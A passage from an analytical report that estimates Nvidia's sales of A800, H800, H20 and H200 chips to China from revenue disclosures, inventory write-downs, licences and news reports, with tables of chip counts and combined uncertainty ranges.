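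Assuming the $4.5 billion charge covered exactly the chips that Nvidia had planned to deliver by July but couldn't, it comes to about $4,900 per chip, or 43% of the price. The cost per chip would be lower if the charge also covered commitments for later deliveries, and higher if some parts were reused or cancelled.

The next table therefore tries three costs. The 50% figure is a deliberately high assumption with no direct evidence behind it.

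| Assumed production cost | Stock, $1.9 billion | Purchase obligations, $2.6 billion | Whole charge, $4.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3,200 (28% of price) | 594,000 | 813,000 | 1.41 million |
| $4,560 (40% of price) | 417,000 | 570,000 | 987,000 |
| $5,700 (50% of price) | 333,000 | 456,000 | 789,000 |

On these assumptions, the charge would equal the cost of 0.8 to 1.4 million complete H20s. This range is a very weak bound, and the number of H20s Nvidia had planned to make from this material could fall outside it.

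The main problem is that the purchase obligations were for parts and production. If Nvidia had promised to buy $1,500 of memory for each future H20 and nothing else, $2.6 billion would cover memory for 1.73 million chips, more than twice the highest figure in that column. But some of the money may have been for circuit boards or other server parts, in which case the table overstates the number of chips. The charge also leaves out whatever Nvidia reused.

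#### Finished chips

The number of finished H20s in April was certainly smaller than the totals for the whole charge. If all $1.9 billion of stock had been finished chips costing $3,200 each, Nvidia would have had 594,000. In January 2025, finished goods made up only about a third of Nvidia's inventory by value. Applying that proportion to the H20 stock gives roughly 110,000 to 190,000 finished chips, depending on the cost per chip. The H20's mix of finished and unfinished goods may have differed from that of Nvidia's other products, especially since the company was preparing for a surge in deliveries.

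In August, Kress said Nvidia had supply ready and could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if political obstacles cleared. At $11,400 each, that is 175,000 to 439,000 chips. Adding the H20s Nvidia had just sold outside China raises the range to about 230,000 to 500,000. This is more than the estimate of finished chips in April, but Nvidia had four months to complete part-built ones.

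This cross-check is imperfect because Kress's range depended on licences and customers' decisions as well as supply, and she added that Nvidia could build more if orders arrived. The low end may therefore reflect cautious demand, with more chips available. Still, the evidence makes it more plausible that Nvidia had a few hundred thousand H20s finished or quick to finish than a million in a warehouse.

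### What happened to the written-down stock

A write-down lowers the value of stock in the accounts, but the company may still sell it later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the May call that the company was writing off inventory "that cannot be sold or repurposed". But by the end of July, Nvidia had sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, that is 50,000 to 65,000 chips, or about 57,000 at the central price. The customer may have paid a different price, since Nvidia had recently seen no market for the chip outside China.

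Nvidia had already counted the cost of these H20s as a loss in April. When it found a buyer, it recorded the full $650 million as revenue and released $180 million of the reserve from the earlier charge, which lowered its costs for the July quarter. *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* (Paoli, 2025) described the $180 million as a benefit to the "topline", or revenue. An analyst who treated it as revenue and divided it by $11,400 per chip would get about 16,000 chips instead of 57,000.

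The release reduced Nvidia's net H20 charge for the half-year by 4%, from $4,538 million to $4,358 million. Nvidia's FY2026 annual report still gives the original charge as $4.5 billion and doesn't list any later H20 release separately.

The annual report sets a rough limit on later releases. Across all products, Nvidia reversed $1.5 billion of past provisions in FY2026, through sales of written-down stock and settlements with suppliers. Of that, $436 million came in the quarter to April and at least $180 million in the quarter to July. H20 releases in the second half of the year were therefore at most about $0.9 billion, even if no other product contributed. At least three-quarters of the April charge had not been reversed by January 2026. Nvidia may have scrapped some of the written-off stock by then, which would not have produced a release.

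#### Why these chips don't belong in a China total

Nvidia said it sold the $650 million of H20s to an "unrestricted customer outside of China" and reported no H20 sales to China-based customers that quarter. An unrestricted customer could not be a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, which would also have needed a licence. The roughly 57,000 chips therefore belong in the total for the customer's country, which Nvidia has not named.

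If a Chinese company rented some of these chips from their foreign owner, those chips would belong in an estimate of rented foreign computing, not in sales to China.

The rest of the written-down stock doesn't count towards any country's sales until Nvidia sells it. If Nvidia later sells some of it to a Chinese customer under licence, the revenue from that sale will include those chips, so adding them again from the April charge would count them twice.

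## Counting H20s after sales were allowed again

Nvidia sold China only about 5,000 H20s, for roughly $60 million, under the licences that the US government granted in August 2025. News reports that summer suggested far more. They described a US promise to allow sales, an order for 300,000 new chips, and possible revenue of $2 billion to $5 billion in a single quarter. A count of chips sold should not include the order or the possible revenue.

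### From a promise to a licence

In mid-July 2025, three months after the licence requirement began, Nvidia said US authorities had assured it that they would grant licences soon. According to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025), a Reuters article, the Trump administration described the reversal as part of negotiations over rare earth magnets, whose export Beijing had limited. Sales therefore depended on negotiations between the two governments as well as on Nvidia and its customers.

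On 29 July, Reuters' sources said the Commerce Department had still not approved any licences. Kress told investors on 27 August that the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and that a few Chinese customers had since received licences. Nvidia dates the grants to August in its annual report. Fortune (2025) put the first licences in July, probably confusing the start of the review with the first approvals. Nvidia's fiscal quarter ended on 27 July, so the July date could wrongly suggest that the quarter included licensed sales.

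The US government also wanted a share of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. President Trump confirmed the plan on 11 August, and Kress said on Nvidia's August call that the government was expected to receive 15%. In its November quarterly report, Nvidia wrote "15% or more". The government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect when Nvidia released its annual report in February 2026.

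The government's 15% share could affect a chip count through Nvidia's accounting or its pricing. If Nvidia recorded the full price as revenue and the government's share as a cost, dividing revenue by price would still work. If it recorded only the 85% it kept, $60 million of revenue would represent about $71 million of sales, or 6,200 chips instead of 5,300 at $11,400 each. Nvidia might also have raised its price to about $13,400 to keep the same amount per chip, in which case $60 million of sales would represent only 4,500 chips. These differences are small because sales were small. On $5 billion of revenue, the accounting method alone would have changed the count by 77,000 chips.

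### The order for 300,000 chips

Reuters reported on 29 July that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s the previous week from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. Reuters cited two sources, one of whom said strong Chinese demand had led Nvidia not to rely only on its existing stock.

Nvidia placed this order with a supplier and committed to pay for it. Unlike the purchases by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba described earlier, the order didn't commit any Chinese company to buy chips. Nvidia was still asking potential customers for new paperwork, including forecasts of how many chips their own clients would order.

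The timing also makes it unlikely that the chips reached customers in 2025. Huang had said that month that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, which, counting from late July, would put the first new chips in about April 2026. Any H20s Nvidia sold in the autumn of 2025 would almost certainly have come from stock.

The same sources put that stock at 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, more than the 230,000 to 500,000 finished or nearly finished chips implied by Kress's forecast and Nvidia's sale outside China. Their figure is also hard to reconcile with the $1.9 billion of H20 inventory that Nvidia wrote down in April. If all 600,000 to 700,000 chips had been complete by then, the write-down would come to only $2,700 to $3,200 per chip, compared with the previous section's lowest estimate of $3,200 for the full production cost.

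Both figures could still be right. Nvidia may have finished more chips between April and July using parts it had already promised to buy, or Reuters' sources may have counted chips that still needed memory and packaging. The Information reported after Huang's visit to Beijing that Nvidia had told customers its H20 stock was limited. But several hundred thousand chips could count as limited when customers had recently asked for a million.

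### Beijing's objections

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including a possible "back door". Nvidia denied that its chips had one. On 12 August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Later that month, The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the chip.

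The production halt makes the 300,000 figure even less useful, because TSMC may never have made many of those chips. The halt is consistent with Kress's statement a few days later that Nvidia could ship billions of dollars' worth, because stopping production would have left the existing stock available to sell.

In its annual report, Nvidia says that the Chinese government discouraged customers from "purchasing, importing, or using" its data-center products, including those designed to comply with US export rules. This describes pressure on buyers, which is weaker than a ban. Reports of such pressure, like US licences, are a poor guide to the exact number of chips sold. Nvidia sold a few thousand H20s after the warnings began, so entering zero from August onward would also have been slightly wrong.

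### The revenue that followed

The table sets the main announcements beside the H20 revenue from China that Nvidia went on to report.

| Nvidia's accounting period | What had been announced or reported | H20 revenue from China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | US promise of licences; order for 300,000 chips | None |
| Quarter to 26 October 2025 | First licences; possible sales of $2 billion to $5 billion | About $50 million |
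| Quarter to 25 January 2026 | No new H20 approval needed for customers already licensed | About $10 million |
| Half-year to 26 July 2026 | US licences for the H200 as well | No separate amount; Nvidia blamed Chinese restrictions for blocking H20 sales |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Larger sales of licensed Hopper chips | No separate amount |

Nvidia (2025) confirmed in its August results that none of its H20 revenue for the July quarter came from China-based customers. It left H20 sales to China out of its revenue forecast for the October quarter, and Kress mentioned the $2 billion to $5 billion only as a possibility. The published transcript of the August call prints "should" ship, which would make her remark a prediction, followed by a correction to "could".

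In November, Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 revenue to date under the licences, and called the chip's sales in the quarter "insignificant". The $50 million was 1% to 2.5% of the amount Kress had said was possible. She said large purchase orders never came because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China, according to TrendForce, which cited CNBC.

Her explanation suggests that a shortage of orders, rather than of chips or licences, held sales back, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies had lost interest in the H20. In September 2025, Reuters reported in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg that the H20 cost $10,000 to $12,000 and that companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite official pressure. Nvidia also had a reason to stress competition, since it was asking Washington to let it sell China a more advanced chip. The revenue figure is useful whichever explanation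 is right, because it reflects the combined effect of licences, official pressure and demand.

The FY2026 annual report raised the total to about $60 million. The table's $10 million for the January quarter is the difference between two rounded figures, so the true amount could be from almost nothing to about $20 million. Counting the whole $60 million once is safer than estimating each quarter separately. At $11,400 per chip, $60 million comes to 5,300 H20s. Allowing for rounding and for prices between $10,000 and $13,000 gives a range of 4,200 to 6,500.

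Epoch AI's count doesn't appear to include these licensed sales. Adding them to the adjusted estimate of 1.44 million H20s sold to China raises it by less than 0.4%, to about 1.445 million.

#### A second look at 2024

The October 2025 quarter also gives a rough check on H20 sales a year earlier. Revenue from customers headquartered in China was $8.1 billion in the quarter to 27 October 2024 and $3.0 billion in the same quarter a year later. Without the $50 million of H20s in the 2025 figure, the difference is $5.2 billion.

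Some of that fall came from other products. The same subtraction gave a result 23% too high for the April and July quarters of 2025, when H20 revenue was known. Correcting the $5.2 billion for an error of that size gives about $4.2 billion of H20 revenue in the October 2024 quarter, or 15% of Nvidia's compute revenue. Epoch AI's 13% share would give $3.6 billion.

At $12,200 per chip, the gap between those estimates is about 53,000 H20s in one quarter. The comparison is too crude to justify replacing Epoch AI's figure, because the error may have differed between the two periods. But it fits the earlier evidence that H20 sales started slowly in 2024 and that a constant 13% share understates sales in the later quarters.

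### How much a premature count would have added

An estimator should not count permissions, licences or production orders as chip sales until Nvidia reports revenue from them. In September 2025, an estimator should have kept the H20 total at 1.44 million and listed the $2 billion to $5 billion separately as possible future sales. When Nvidia reported $50 million in H20 revenue in November, the estimator could have added about 4,400 chips and removed the separate entry.

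The next table shows the effect of adding the announced quantities straight away. It compares each quantity with the 1.44 million total and with the 409,000 H20s Nvidia sold to China in FY2026. Dollar amounts use the central price of $11,400.

| Amount wrongly added | H20s | Increase in the running total | Increase in the FY2026 count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion of possible sales | 175,000 | 12% | 43% |
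| 300,000-chip production order | 300,000 | 21% | 73% |
| $5 billion of possible sales | 439,000 | 30% | 107% |
| Production order and $5 billion together | 739,000 | 51% | 181% |
| Production order and reported stock | 900,000–1,000,000 | 63–69% | 220–244% |

The 300,000 chips alone are about 57 times the number sold under the licences. At about $11,400 each, they would have brought in $3.4 billion, which is too much for Nvidia to have plausibly called insignificant.

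The $2 billion to $5 billion of possible sales would have come from the 600,000 to 700,000 chips in stock, none of which Nvidia had sold yet, so including both in a total would count some chips twice.

The error is smaller when measured in computing power, because an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. The production order would have added 45,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all legal purchases. The order and $5 billion of sales together would have added 111,000, almost a quarter of it. The H20s Nvidia sold under licence add about 800.

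### H20s in the 2026 Hopper figures

Revenue figures that cover more than one chip can also lead to overcounting. In the October 2025 quarter, Hopper products brought in about $2 billion worldwide, according to a summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, and the H20 accounted for only $50 million of that. An analyst who treated all Hopper revenue as H20 revenue would have counted 175,000 chips instead of 4,400.

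Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. AsiaOne reports this total from Kress but likewise does not split it between H20s and H200s. If it all came from H20s at $11,400 each, Nvidia would have sold about 211,000 of them, which would raise the running count by 15%.

The $2.4 billion is very unlikely to have come from H20s. In its report for the previous quarter, Nvidia linked its licensed shipments to the H200 programme, and it had already said that Chinese restrictions were preventing H20 sales. The best central estimate for H20s in the $2.4 billion is therefore zero, though Nvidia has not ruled out a small number. The revenue should be assigned to the H200, which needs a separate count based on its own price.

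## Counting H200s approved for China

Nvidia probably sold Chinese customers between 80,000 and 132,000 H200s under US licences by late October 2026. Published figures for the same programme range from about 10,000 chips per company to more than two million, because they variously count orders, licences, import approvals, stock or deliveries. A report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is consistent with Nvidia's accounts only if Nvidia still owns most of those chips.

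### Why the product name doesn't help

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and sold few elsewhere, so nearly all H20 revenue came from China. The H200 is sold worldwide, so an estimate of its total sales doesn't show how many went to China. Adding China's H200s to a worldwide H200 total would count them twice.

Worldwide sales give only a hint of how many H200s China has bought. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the US think tank Institute for Progress, puts combined sales of the H100 and H200 at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and only 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Most other customers had moved on to newer chips, so a jump in Hopper sales during 2026 could well come from China. But Nvidia no longer publishes enough detail to measure such a jump, so the count has to rely on the few figures the company has given for its licensed sales to China. Errors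 in this count also matter more than they did for the H20, because one H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of an H20.

### What the US approved

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the regulations only in January 2026, after President Trump's December 2025 announcement. Under the new rule, officials review export applications case by case for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X. Two of the rule's conditions limit the quantity exported.

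The first is a volume cap. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States, counted from the product's first US shipment to the date of the licence application. IFP estimated the cap for the H200 as follows:

1. Nvidia sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.
2. About half, or 2.1 million, were H200s, because large shipments of the H200 began only around the third quarter of 2024.
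3. About 75% of those, or 1.575 million, went into US data centers.
4. Half of that is 787,500.

IFP's better-known figure of up to one million chips is an upper limit for the H200 and MI325X together. It allows for the possibility that Nvidia sold more chips, or placed more of them in the US, than these steps assume. H200s alone would reach a million only if US customers had received 2 million of them, or 95% of IFP's worldwide total. The estimate could also be too high, since applying the same steps to Nvidia's own total of 4 million Hopper chips outside China gives 750,000. The cap will probably not rise much, because US customers now mostly buy newer chips.

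The second condition requires the applicant to certify that the exports won't delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for US users. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200 stock would break this condition, but strong evidence that making new H200s would. If so, Nvidia's existing stock was a more realistic limit on exports than the volume cap.

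#### The government's 25%

The US government's 25% charge on H200s bound for China is legally an import tariff, though news reports often describe it as a cut of Nvidia's sales, like the 15% the government wanted from the H20. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia says its licences require an inspection in the United States before a chip goes to the customer. The chip therefore enters the US on its way to China, and Nvidia owes 25% on it at the border.

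Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. The tariff is therefore a cost to Nvidia and not part of the price, so an estimator can divide revenue by price as usual. An estimator who assumed that the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported for the October quarter was the 75% left after the tariff would raise it to $3.2 billion, and count about 30,000 chips that Nvidia didn't sell.

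### From orders to deliveries

The table follows the H200 through 2026.

| Stage | When reported | Number of H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered by Chinese companies | January | More than 2 million |
| Made and available, if Nvidia had sold none | Early March | About 950,000 |
| Allowed under the US volume cap (IFP's estimate) | March | 787,500 to 1 million |
| Licensed by the US | May to August | Up to 100,000 per company, with ten approved companies |
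| Import approvals under discussion in Beijing | July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong | November | About 600,000 |
| Received by several large internet companies | November | About 10,000 each |

The order figure is the least useful. At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, the 2 million H200s ordered would cost $54 billion, more than twice Nvidia's revenue from all Chinese customers in FY2025. The orders are also about twice the highest estimate of the US cap, so Nvidia could not legally have filled them all.

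The 950,000 chips consist of 700,000 that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in late 2025 and about 250,000 that it made for China by early March. IFP reports that Nvidia then stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and shifted the capacity to its next generation of chips. In mid-March Jensen Huang said production for China would restart. It is unclear how many more H200s followed.

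Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In August, James put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips. That implies a maximum of one million chips, but the total could be much lower because some companies may have received much smaller allowances. Nvidia said that same month that the licences covered "small amounts" of H200s, which also suggests a lower total, since a million would be worth $27 billion.

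Beijing was stricter than Washington. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported in July that officials in Beijing were willing to let some companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. Total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000, or at most a fifth of the theoretical US allowance. Chips need permission from both governments to reach the mainland, so the smaller number limits deliveries.

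#### When the first chips arrived

Three reports appear to disagree about when deliveries began. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, as saying in mid-July that deliveries to China had begun in very limited numbers. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) also places the first shipments in the quarter that ended on 26 July. But James reported on 21 August that H200s had finally reached China, after Beijing approved imports for ByteDance and Tencent.

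Nvidia most likely shipped some chips in July and Chinese customs let them in some weeks later. The July date is the relevant one for counting revenue, but August is a safer starting point for counting chips in the mainland.

One of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November. If "several" means three to five companies, that is 30,000 to 50,000 chips. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes. Some of those chips may have been smuggled, and a count of Nvidia's licensed sales should include only those that Nvidia originally sold under a licence.

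### Nvidia's revenue from licensed H200s

Nvidia has given a dollar figure for its licensed Hopper sales to China for only one quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026. It gave an upper limit for the previous quarter. The table converts both figures to numbers of chips, using three prices per chip.

| Quarter | Licensed sales to China | Chips at $30,000 | Chips at $27,000 | Chips at $25,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
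| To 26 April 2026 | No amount given; probably none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 26 July 2026 | Less than $0.89 billion | Under 30,000 | Under 33,000 | Under 36,000 |
| To 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 80,000 | 89,000 | 96,000 |

The July limit is Nvidia's ceiling of 1% of Data Center revenue, and the true figure could be far lower. The October amount, $2.4 billion, comes from Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive the week before. It was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in Data Center revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg article, gives the same amount as Reuters and Caixin, but all three took it from one earnings call, so their agreement confirms only what Kress said.

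Adding the two quarters gives the range of 80,000 to 132,000 chips. The low end is based on almost no sales in July and a price of $30,000, and the high end on July sales at the limit and a price of $25,000. At a price of $27,000, the range narrows to 89,000 to 122,000.

#### How good is the price?

Nvidia was reportedly offering the H200 to Chinese customers for $27,000 in early 2026. IFP compares this with US online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, and notes that large American buyers may pay less than $27,000. Hopper chips have averaged about $25,000 outside China, so $25,000 to $30,000 is a reasonable price range.

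The street price in China is useless for this purpose. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or roughly $112,000 per chip. Dividing $2.4 billion by that would give only 21,000 chips. AsiaOne put the price a year earlier at about a third of that, or around $300,000 per server. Subtracting $75,000 for the rest of the server leaves about $28,000 per chip. This figure is rough and comes from an unofficial market, but it suggests that resellers have kept most of the later increase.

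Sales of complete servers could distort the estimate more. Kress spoke of Hopper "products", which could include servers as well as chips. If Nvidia had sold all of the October quarter's chips in its own servers, each with the same $75,000 of other parts, $2.4 billion would cover only about 66,000 chips. This is an extreme case, because Nvidia has usually sold most of its chips without the server.

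#### The inventory charge

Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for the H200 in the first half of FY2027 because demand had fallen. Like the much larger H20 charge of 2025, it covers both stock and purchase obligations, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. Nvidia's production costs averaged 25% of revenue in the July quarter. If the same ratio applied to the H200, a $27,000 chip would cost about $6,750 to make, and the whole charge would equal the cost of 59,000 chips, a small part of the 950,000 that Nvidia had reportedly made.

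That doesn't prove the stock was small. Nvidia could write off nearly all its unsold H20s because it saw no other market for them. It can sell H200s elsewhere, so it had less reason to write off unsold ones.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, about six to seven times the licensed sales that Nvidia reported eleven days later. There are several possible explanations for the gap, and most can be checked against Nvidia's filings.

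#### Did Nvidia record the sales earlier?

Licensed H200 sales from the start of the programme to 25 October can't have included 600,000 chips. They came to less than $3.3 billion, enough for at most 132,000 chips at $25,000 each. At 600,000 chips, the average price would be below $5,500, which is probably less than they cost to make. Some of the revenue also paid for chips that ByteDance, Tencent and others had already brought into the mainland.

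The regional figures support the same conclusion. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong was $12.4 billion across all products in the half-year to July. Even if all of it had come from H200s, it would have been less than $15 billion.

Chinese companies might instead have paid for chips in advance. Such payments don't count as revenue, but they do appear on the balance sheet. On 26 July, Nvidia held $2.8 billion in advances from all its customers, up from $160 million in January. That is enough to pay in full for 104,000 H200s. So by July, Chinese buyers had not paid in full for anywhere near 600,000 chips, though they could have put down deposits on that many.

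#### Do server makers own them?

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, most of them headquartered in Taiwan, and its revenue from Taiwanese customers seems at first to support this explanation. That revenue rose from $12.0 billion in the April quarter to $27.0 billion in the July quarter. The $15.0 billion increase is almost exactly what 600,000 H200s would cost at $25,000 each.

It is very probably a coincidence. Nvidia attributes the growth in its Data Center revenue that quarter to Blackwell Ultra, a newer chip. Revenue from US customers fell by $3.7 billion in the same quarter, which suggests that some American companies began buying through Taiwanese server makers. The licences also name specific Chinese customers. If a Taiwanese company had bought H200s to build servers for one of them, Nvidia should have counted the chips in its licensed shipments to China, which were under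 1% of Data Center revenue.

Server makers may well own some of the chips in Hong Kong, but Nvidia's licensed revenue should already include those chips, so they can't explain the gap.

#### Does Nvidia still own them?

This is possible, judging by the size of Nvidia's inventory. At $6,750 each, 600,000 H200s would have cost $4.1 billion to make, or 59% of the $6.9 billion of finished goods Nvidia had in July. That is a large share for an old product, but Nvidia ships new chips quickly, so its stock of other finished goods could be small. The full 950,000 would have made up 94%, which is much harder to believe. Nvidia had probably either sold some of them outside China by July or never made that many.

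The chips' location is harder to explain than their number. Nvidia can't legally send an H200 to Hong Kong without a licence, and it must first bring the chip into the US for inspection and pay the tariff. On 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have paid $4.1 billion if the tariff applies to the full selling price, and about $1 billion even if it applies only to the production cost. Nvidia would be unlikely to spend that much to move unsold chips to a border it knew was mostly closed, but it might have done so in late summer, when Beijing had started to approve imports and larger approvals seemed likely.

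The July balance sheet doesn't cover what Nvidia moved or built afterwards. The inventory table for 25 October is a better test because Reuters published its report only twelve days later. If finished goods were well under $4 billion, Nvidia almost certainly didn't own 600,000 H200s, unless it had already written them down. A large write-down is unlikely, because writing off $4.1 billion would have lowered gross margin for the October quarter by 3.5 percentage points, and the margin was 74.8%, slightly above Nvidia's August forecast.

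#### Is the figure wrong?

Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a number this large, and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The sources could also have been right about the number but wrong about where the chips were. If Nvidia began 2026 with 700,000 H200s and sold 89,000 to 122,000 of them to China, it would have 578,000 to 611,000 left. The 600,000 could be what remained of the original stock, with only part of it in Hong Kong. This match is only suggestive, because it ignores sales to other countries and the 250,000 chips that Nvidia made later.

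Smuggling is a poor explanation for the gap, because traders would have had to divert to Hong Kong more than a quarter of all the H200s Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The two remaining explanations are that Nvidia still owns most of the chips and that far fewer than 600,000 of them are in Hong Kong. Both could be partly true. Neither would change the sales estimate of 80,000 to 132,000, but counting the warehouse figure as sold would multiply the H200 total by at least five.

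### Sold to China but not in the mainland

Nvidia has probably sold some of the chips in Hong Kong. It normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, which can happen in a Hong Kong warehouse. Hong Kong has its own customs border with the mainland, so a chip can wait there for months after the sale. Nvidia's regional table assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and the China line includes Hong Kong anyway.

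Three hypothetical pallets in the same warehouse show how little the location reveals.

| Owner of the pallet | Has Nvidia recorded a sale? | Region in Nvidia's table | In the mainland? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | No | None | No |
| A Chinese internet company | Yes | China (including Hong Kong) | No |
| A Taiwanese server maker | Yes | Taiwan | No |

The third pallet should still be part of the licensed sales Kress reported, if the server maker bought the chips for a licensed Chinese customer. Her figure is therefore a better basis for counting H200s than the regional table.

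Nvidia had sold 80,000 to 132,000 chips under license, and large internet companies may have received 30,000 to 50,000 of them in the mainland. That leaves 30,000 to 102,000 that Nvidia had sold but those companies had not brought into the mainland. These chips may not all be in Hong Kong. James reports that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland, so some may be running in data centers elsewhere in Asia. Server makers may still be working on others.

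### The November halt

According to AsiaOne, Kress told investors on 17 November that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's import limits are the obvious cause, since Nvidia has little reason to ship chips that customers can't import. Caixin also points to the change of leadership, describing Nvidia's new management as clearly more cautious about China than Huang was. The tariff probably wasn't decisive. Even if Nvidia paid it on the full $27,000 price, the tariff and production cost together would take up about half of that, and the rest would be gross profit.

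For the quarter that ends on 31 January 2027, an estimator should enter zero H200 sales for now. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, confirms that the company's forecast includes no Data Center compute revenue from China. This forecast is weak evidence by itself, since the one for the October quarter also left out China, though a similar forecast for the April quarter turned out to be about right. This time Kress has also said that shipments have stopped, but she didn't say when, so Nvidia could have shipped some chips between 26 October and her announcement.

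The same forecast puts the gross margin at 71% to 72%, about three points lower than in the October quarter. Three points of margin on $130 billion of revenue is roughly $4 billion, close to the cost of 600,000 H200s. But Nvidia has not linked the lower margin to the H200, and it is also starting to sell a new generation of chips, which often costs more to produce at first. The forecast therefore doesn't imply that Nvidia is about to write off H200s. A write-down would show that Nvidia owned unsold H200s, and roughly what they cost.

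The halt applies to Nvidia's shipments, not to chips that Chinese companies have already bought. If Beijing approves more imports, the number of H200s in mainland China could keep rising for months while Nvidia's sales stay at zero.

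## Adding up the total and checking it against other estimates

Nvidia sold about 1.68 million A800s, H800s and H20s to China, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.1 million. Together they have the computing power of about 371,000 H100s. Analysts' estimates for 2024 and Nvidia's own worldwide figures fit this total reasonably well. But the market research firm IDC counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025 alone, more than four times the number of H20s that Nvidia's revenue can account for.

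### The ledger

| Product | Sold to China | 90% interval | H100e | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | 121,000 | 93,000–158,000 | 38,000 | Fair: China's share of revenue is known roughly, its split with the H800 is not |
| H800 | 116,000 | 94,000–144,000 | 116,000 | Fair, for the same reason |
| H20 | 1,445,000 | 1.1–1.9 million | 216,000 | Good for 2025, when Nvidia disclosed the revenue; weak for 2024 |
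| Total | 1,682,000 | 1.3–2.1 million | 371,000 | |

The H200 has a separate table because it isn't a China-specific chip and many of the H200s sold have not reached the mainland. The second row is part of the first, so adding them would double-count.

| H200 | Chips | Range | H100e | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold under US licences | 90,000 | 80,000–132,000 | 90,000 | Good: disclosed revenue and a reported price |
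| Delivered to the mainland | 40,000 | 30,000–50,000 | 40,000 | Weak: one unnamed source, who gave no exact number of companies |

The 90,000 covers only the quarter to October 2026, so it is more likely too low than too high. According to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August. If Nvidia had recorded those sales by 26 July, the total would be 110,000. At $27,000 each, the 20,000 chips would have brought in $540 million, within the limit Nvidia gave for the July quarter.

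The H20 interval matters most because H20s make up 86% of the chips. For FY2025, the top of the revenue range, $17.8 billion, is 1.34 times the central value, and the top of the price range is 1.22 times its central value. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.64, but this applies only if both errors are at their limits at once. If the errors are independent, the combined ratio is 1.43, and H20 sales for the year are between 0.74 and 1.52 million. Adding the much more certain figure for the quarter to April 2025 gives the 1.1 to 1.9 million in the table.

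### Combining the ranges

The three low ends add up to 1.29 million chips, and the three high ends to 2.20 million. As with Epoch AI's quarterly intervals, this range is too wide unless the errors all go in the same direction. Each count has a 5% chance of falling below its low end, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000.

If the errors in the three chip estimates are independent, squaring the distance from each central value to its high end, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the same distance for the total. The distances are about 68,000 H100e for the H20, 12,000 for the A800 and 28,000 for the H800. This puts the high end of the total about 74,000 H100e above its central value, compared with 108,000 if the distances are simply added. The same method, using the distances to the low ends, gives the bottom of the range.

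| | Central value | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1.68 million | 1.34–2.14 million | 1.29–2.20 million |
| H100e | 371,000 | 314,000–445,000 | 288,000–478,000 |

The choice makes little difference to the number of chips, because the H20's error is much larger than those of the A800 and H800. It matters more when the total is measured in H100e, where the H800 has more weight and the range for shared errors is 45% wider.

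Some of the errors are probably shared. All three counts are too low if China's reported share of revenue leaves out chips invoiced in Singapore, and too high if server parts make up more of Nvidia's revenue than the price ranges allow for. But the A800 and H800 errors offset each other, since attributing too much of their combined revenue to one leaves too little for the other. The range that treats the errors as independent is the better default. If there is good evidence of a shared error, it is better to correct the central values than to widen the range in both directions.

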